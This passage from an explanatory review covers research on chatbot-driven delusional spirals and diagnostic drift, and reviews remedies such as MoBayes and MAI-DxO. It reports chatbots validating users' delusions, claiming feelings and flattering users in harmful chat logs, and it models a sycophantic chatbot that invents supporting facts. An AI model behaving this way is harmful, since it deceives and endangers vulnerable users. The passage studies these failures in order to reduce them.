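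The effect of a longer conversation depends on the model. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played a user who becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The team sent five models the same worrying messages after none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast was already at 1.65 with no earlier conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 responded more safely as the conversation grew.

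A model that weighs evidence well should become more concerned over a hundred turns of increasingly strange claims, as those last two did, because the claims are evidence that the user is unwell. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as whether a model treats earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate". They tested only one invented user and mostly collected one reply per message, but the models differed by far more than small variations in wording could explain.

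Models also differ in how soon they respond to signs of mental illness. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a user who slides from mildly odd experiences into psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the problem as clinical on day 3 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 21, while four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7 but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature. Psychosis is itself a rare explanation for a few mildly odd messages, so a model can also infer illness too soon.

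### How agreement can mislead a rational user

All these tests either fixed the user's messages in advance or had another model play the user, so they measure drift only in the language model. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study drift in the user. Its simulated chatbot simply tends to agree with the user, with no opinion of its own and no plan to convince anyone.

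The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
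3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, and may invent it.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule as if the chatbot had picked at random. Each fact multiplies her odds by 1.5 in the direction it points.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of chatbot sycophancy. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which takes 12 more facts for that view than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. With one that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts, it happened in half the conversations, because the user became convinced of whichever opinion she happened to express first. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with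 an impartial chatbot.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem without eliminating it, and their numbers show why. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two facts supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), although only 40% of all facts do. When she says they are safe, the chatbot can support her 84% of the time. Count each multiplication by 1.5 as one step. If p is her belief that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot is always sycophantic, her average movement toward that belief in one round is

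p × (0.64 − 0.36) − (1 − p) × (0.84 − 0.16) = 0.96p − 0.68

At 50%, she moves toward the truth by 0.2 steps a round, as she would with an impartial chatbot. Above about 71%, the chatbot's true statements push her, on average, further from the truth. An unlucky run of three facts takes her from 50% to 77%, past that threshold.

Her mistake is in the fourth step, where she treats selected facts as random ones, like the listener who ignores why a speaker reported only certain coin flips. She is perfectly rational only in the sense that she calculates correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot.

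Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is. She was misled much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when sycophancy was moderate. Bayes' rule limits how often a well-informed user can become confident in a false claim. If she starts from even odds, she can reach 99 to 1 in favor of a false claim in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. A user who is often certain of false claims must therefore misunderstand the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase in how often users are misled would affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

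The result also depends on the 50% starting point. If the false belief starts at 1 to 1,000, this user almost never voices it, so the chatbot almost never supports it. But worried people often ask about things they think are unlikely. Suppose a user with those odds asks about a brain tumour in every message, and a truthful but selective chatbot chooses from the same mix of facts. Her odds then move 0.28 steps toward a tumour each round, and after about 60 rounds she considers a tumour as likely as not.

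This calculation, like the original model, assumes that the chatbot never runs out of new, independent facts and that the user learns nothing from anyone else. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) finds, in a related mathematical model, that strong enough outside evidence can reverse even a self-sustaining false belief.

An experiment with people supports part of this account. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and GPT-5.1 showed them another set. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel more confident, even though 8-10-12 fits both rules.

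When the sets were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With GPT-5.1's default behaviour, 5.9% did, about the same as when it was told to confirm each guess (8.4%). Confidence rose by a similar amount in those two groups. More people dropped out of the random group, but counting them as failures would still leave a success rate of about 25%. So a chatbot can make people surer of a wrong answer without being told to agree with them. Three rounds of a number puzzle can't show whether the effect keeps growing, or how strong it is for beliefs that people care about.

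### Chat logs from people who describe spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who were psychologically harmed by their chatbot use, according to them or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but a minority were very long, which raised the average to about 82.

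The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 features to look for, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. An AI model then checked every message for them. On a test sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. After correcting for chance, its agreement with them was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the human raters' agreement with one another (0.61). The rates are therefore approximate:

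- 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking.
- 21.2% of chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot had feelings or was conscious.
- 37.5% of chatbots' messages attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send and receive them.

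These figures come from 19 harmful cases and can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, others came through journalists, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. Without logs from ordinary users, we also can't tell whether flattery was more common in these conversations than in harmless ones.

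A better starting point for estimating frequency is OpenAI's figure, cited by Nicholls and colleagues, that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 900 million users, that would be 630,000 people. But the figure includes people who would have been ill without a chatbot and leaves out those whose false beliefs don't look like psychosis or mania.

The logs contain both sides of the conversation, so they offer some evidence on whether the user or the chatbot sustains a delusion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 people to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's own earlier messages mattered more over time. On average, their accumulated influence roughly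 tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's earlier messages and the user's own each raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a factor of about 1.5.

This looks like anchoring on a larger scale, with each delusional reply making the next one more likely. In the statistical model, however, every message's influence fades at a fixed rate, so the total must eventually level off, and the analysis can't test whether this happens in real conversations. The order of the messages also doesn't prove that one caused another, because two delusional replies in a row may both result from the same long-running story. The AI model that labelled each message also saw the three before it, so neighbouring labels may share errors that look like influence.

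Researchers could test the chatbot's side of this directly by replaying the logs, as in *DelusionEval*, and replacing the chatbot's earlier delusional replies with neutral ones. Testing the user's side is harder, because it would mean exposing people to a chatbot that might make them ill.

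## What reduces the drift?

Most remedies address only one cause of drift. A model can do the arithmetic correctly and still agree with a frightened user, or ignore the user's opinion and still neglect the base rate. Remedies also have drawbacks, the most serious of which is a greater risk of missing a rare condition that is present. In the worked example, about one in five people who report all five details has a tumour. A well-calibrated model ranks tension headache first for everyone in this group, so its top answer is wrong for that one in five. It helps them only if it also mentions a tumour as a possibility and recommends an examination.

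### Restoring the base rate

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes and tests scientific hypotheses. The system estimates the model's belief in a hypothesis by repeatedly prompting it to say whether the hypothesis is true and counting the answers. In an example added in February 2026, GPT-4o's belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan started at 0.96. The researchers then gave it 25 facts that supported the claim and 25 that contradicted it, and its belief fell to 0.51. Its new answers apparently depended only on the facts it was given and not on its prior belief.

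An explicit Bayesian step raised the result to 0.74. The step pools the model's answers from before and after the evidence, so with equal numbers of each, the result is roughly the average of 0.96 and 0.51. That may still be too low, because if the claim is simply true or false and the fifty facts cancel out, their combined likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should have stayed at 0.96. The result also depends on how much weight the designer gives the later answers. Counting each one half as much would give about 0.8, and counting each one double would give about 0.66. The test covered one hypothesis and one older model, so it shows that a model can lose its prior but not how often this happens.

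*MoBayes* takes the whole calculation away from the language model. A consultation works as follows:

1. A separate program starts with a table that lists each disease's base rate and how often people with that disease have each symptom.
2. The language model turns the patient's opening message into entries such as "fever: yes", and labels how certain each one is.
3. The program multiplies each disease's probability by the likelihood of each entry, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.
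4. The program picks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The language model words the question and turns the reply into another entry.
5. After at least 12 questions, the program gives a diagnosis if one disease has passed a set threshold. If none passes before the questions run out, it gives no diagnosis.

The program calculates the probabilities without access to the conversation and doesn't pass them to the language model, so the user's fears and the model's earlier replies can't directly change the estimate. The program also chooses the questions, so it records symptoms the user doesn't have as well as those they do. This reduces the bias that arises when a worried user mentions only the symptoms that match a tumour.

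Uncertain answers count for less. If *c* is the weight for how certain an answer is, the program uses

effective likelihood = c × P(answer given disease) + (1 − c)

Suppose clumsiness occurs in 60% of people with a tumour and 20% of people with tension headaches. A plain "yes" has a weight of 1 and a likelihood ratio of 3. "I think so" has a weight of 0.5, which gives effective likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.6 and a ratio of 1.33.

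The main tests used simulated patients. Two sets came from DDxPlus, a synthetic dataset of 49 diseases, and a third came from US medical exam cases. Each set had 100 patients, and the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, handled the language throughout. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right:

| Method | DDxPlus, first simulator | DDxPlus, second simulator | Exam cases |
|---|---|---|---|
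| Model alone, reasoning step by step | 52% | 41% | 71% |
| Model alone, told to apply Bayes' rule | 60% | 41% | 63% |
| MoBayes | 82% | 81% | 70% |

Telling the model to apply Bayes' rule helped in one set and hurt in another. The separate program did far better on DDxPlus, but it had an advantage because its table came from about a million records in the same dataset. On the exam cases, where a language model supplied the likelihoods, the program did no better than step-by-step reasoning.

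Another comparison removed the program's data advantage by having GPT-5.4 both write the table and generate the patients. GPT-5.4-nano then got 70% right with the program and 52% alone, while the full GPT-5.4 got 72% alone. With Gemini models, the small model got 64% with the program and 62% alone, while the large one got 70% alone. So the program can bring a small model close to a large one, but its lead over large models seems to depend on having better data. These patients also suited the program because the researchers had drawn each symptom independently, and the program assumes that symptoms are independent once the disease is fixed. If a real patient described one bad morning in three ways, the program could count them as three separate clues.

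### Common and rare diseases in MoBayes

The likelihoods in the program's table correctly leave out how common each disease is. For example, the share of people with a tumour who have morning headaches doesn't depend on how many people have tumours. The program accounts for prevalence only through the base rate, a separate number that anyone can inspect and change.

The researchers divided the DDxPlus diseases into thirds by prevalence and compared MoBayes with GPT-5.4 working alone. In another run, they replaced the real base rates with equal starting probabilities for all 49 diseases. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right:

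| Diseases | Patients | GPT-5.4 alone | MoBayes, first run | MoBayes, second run, real base rates | MoBayes, second run, equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 55% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Medium | 17 | 71% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Rare | 13 | 54% | 69% | 62% | 77% |
| All | 50 | 60% | 78% | 70% | 70% |

With the real base rates, the program was somewhat less accurate on rare diseases and somewhat more accurate on those of medium prevalence. This trade-off is to be expected, but the differences amount to two patients in each group. The program's own score on common diseases fell from 90% to 70% between the two runs, apparently with the same settings, so differences this small could easily be chance.

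Overall accuracy didn't change when the base rates were equal, probably because the answers to 12 or more well-chosen questions outweigh the base rates, and the most common disease in DDxPlus is only about 200 times as common as the rarest. Base rates still matter in a chat, where a user with a headache may offer only five weak details. Starting from even odds would then make a tumour look almost certain. Base rates that suit the patient may help more. Using separate rates for each age group and sex raised accuracy from 70% to 74%, although that too is a difference of two patients.

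MoBayes can still go wrong when it turns a patient's words into entries in a record. In 41 of the 83 wrong diagnoses that the researchers examined across six language models, the record contained at least three symptoms that the patient didn't have. A model that records one dropped cup as "loss of coordination: yes" would give the program a false symptom in the same way.

When simulated patients were overanxious and reported extra symptoms, MoBayes diagnosed 96% of them, and 79% of those diagnoses were right. A model working alone was right 80% of the time when it gave a diagnosis, but it diagnosed only 40% of these patients. MoBayes therefore diagnosed more of the overanxious patients with about the same accuracy.

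The program can't name a disease that is missing from its table, so it will miss some rare conditions however strong the evidence. It also can't use information that a patient volunteers in reply to a question about something else. If it asked about fever and the patient mentioned an aunt's brain tumour, the tumour would not affect the diagnosis. Raising the threshold for giving a diagnosis from 20% to 90% increased accuracy among diagnosed patients from 81% to 85%, but reduced the share who got a diagnosis from 96% to 68%.

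### Prompts and training

A simpler idea is to ask a model for several estimates and average them. In the earlier tests of single sentences, asking for five weighted estimates made some models' answers less extreme. But in November, Jhang (2026) reported in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that the method isn't a general cure for overreaction. Jhang planned 45 tests in advance, covering anchoring, base rates and other biases. Eleven confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error.

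In a follow-up that used problems with exact answers, asking for weights along with the estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights in the average, instead of counting the estimates equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The request for weights therefore raised the error, probably by changing the estimates. A short step-by-step calculation almost eliminated the error, but it requires numbers that a chatbot user seldom has. Jhang also warns that misleading context can still affect a model with near-perfect arithmetic.

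When a question had three possible answers that covered every case, asking the model for all three probabilities together and rescaling them to add up to 100% reduced the error somewhat. This result is more encouraging for a differential, but the method didn't reliably make the model choose the right answer more often.

Warning a model about bias can make its answers less accurate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested prompts designed to counter bias on GPT-4o-mini and two open models, Llama and Qwen. The prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment problems, including anchoring and base rates. The researchers also suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with bias in the two open models, which reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. This barely affected Llama's other abilities, but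 suppressing judgment biases lowered Qwen's scores on other tasks by up to 19 points. Users of commercial chatbots can't make this kind of change.

Developers can also train a model to revise its estimates better as it receives new information. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule. The program recommended flights to a simulated traveller and revised its estimate of the traveller's preferences after each choice. Its early guesses were often wrong because it had little evidence, but models trained on its guesses did better than models trained only on the right answers. The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and products in an online shop. Those tasks also involve inferring what someone likes, so it's unclear whether the training would help with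 diagnosis.

Medical training alone may not be enough. *MoBayes* tested DiagnosisGPT-34B, a model trained on diagnostic reasoning that states its confidence in each candidate disease. It got 46% of the exam cases right but only 11% and 4% in the two DDxPlus sets. It is an older model, and the researchers had to match its free-text diagnoses to a fixed list, so these scores don't isolate the effect of its training. A model that has learned base rates in training may also need more training before it can be used in a different population, while MoBayes users can edit its table of base rates.

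### Challenging the leading hypothesis

Most remedies for agreement and anchoring are meant to separate the judgment from the conversation. In the biased-patient simulation, giving the transcript to a separate reasoning model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Withholding the question until the end helped a weak model in MINT. Telling a model to discard its assumptions after a clarification helped only in a very small test. The validation rule in the intensive-care study was no better than ignoring the earlier assessment. Telling a model to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy but made its replies colder.

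Another approach is to keep the conversation but assign a component to argue against the current answer. Microsoft's MAI-DxO does this by having one language model play five roles, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions, with a probability for each, and updates it after every finding.
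- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper ways to get the same information.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After the roles debate, the system asks the patient questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, revealing each finding only when the system requested it. The system raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models they tried. With OpenAI's o3, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which could be due to chance, but the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

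In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered expensive scans and got the diagnosis wrong. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin in the first round, and the system asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. After reading cases where the two systems disagreed, Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with improvements like this.

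They didn't test the system with either role removed, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the running differential or the challenger. The versions they compared differed in other ways, such as whether the system could order tests, had a budget, or used several panels in parallel. Dr. Hypothesis is also a language model following an instruction to update "in a Bayesian manner". No separate program checks its arithmetic, so it could lose a prior just as GPT-4o did.

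It's also unclear whether MAI-DxO would reduce drift toward rare explanations. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that in a newer study, published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the results depended heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains were limited in emergencies. Microsoft plans to test the system at a Boston hospital, where ordinary conditions should be more common.

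A challenger can also do harm. If tension headache is first on the list, the challenger must argue for something else, which may well be a tumour. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, wrong suggestions often pushed the right diagnosis out of first place. Making the challenger estimate how common its alternative is, and how often people with the leading condition would report the same details, could limit this, but nobody seems to have tested such a rule.

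### What a user can do

Researchers have tested some possible advice for users, but mostly in simulated conversations and mostly for its effect on general accuracy. No study has shown that this advice keeps real users' conversations from drifting toward rare explanations.

The best-supported advice is to give the facts together. Laban and colleagues found that models did much better when a single message contained all the pieces of a task, although the strongest models in MINT did only slightly worse when facts came one at a time. The message should also say which symptoms are absent, such as weakness or a change in vision, because their absence makes a tumour less likely. But people don't always know which facts matter, so a single message may leave out a clue to a rare disease that a good follow-up question would have revealed. A user can reduce this risk by first asking the model which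 other details would affect its answer.

Some evidence supports leaving out the suspected answer. Models did worse with the biased patient, but that patient also slanted the facts, so stating a belief may do less harm by itself. Users would leave out "I think it's a brain tumour" but still mention the aunt's tumour, which is a fact. However, people are sometimes right about their own bodies, and if they leave out their suspicion, the model may miss a rare condition they would have named. Asking about the suspicion afterwards, in a separate conversation, would let the model consider it without influencing the first answer, but nobody has tested this.

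Asking again in a new conversation removes the model's earlier replies. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o did better with a complete list of facts when no conversation came before it. The benefit may be smaller with newer models, since replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged" barely raised the average score in Li and colleagues' experiments. A new conversation also loses any useful questions and corrections from the old one, unless the user copies them over. If the two answers agree, that is only weak evidence that they are right, because the same model may misjudge the same details twice. A user who keeps starting over until a tumour is no longer among the suggested explanations is also selecting evidence.

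The user can also ask what to expect if a common explanation is correct. For example, they could ask, "If this is tension headache, how often would someone also wake up with pain or drop something, and what should happen over the next two weeks?" The first part makes the model estimate how likely the details are under the common explanation. This is half of the likelihood ratio, and it is easy to forget when a tumour seems to fit. The second part gives the user something to check. This advice follows from Bayes' rule, but none of these studies tested it. The main risk is false reassurance, since remarks playing down the symptoms made ChatGPT Health's advice less urgent in some borderline cases. The user should therefore also ask which symptoms would need urgent attention even if tension headache remains the most likely cause.
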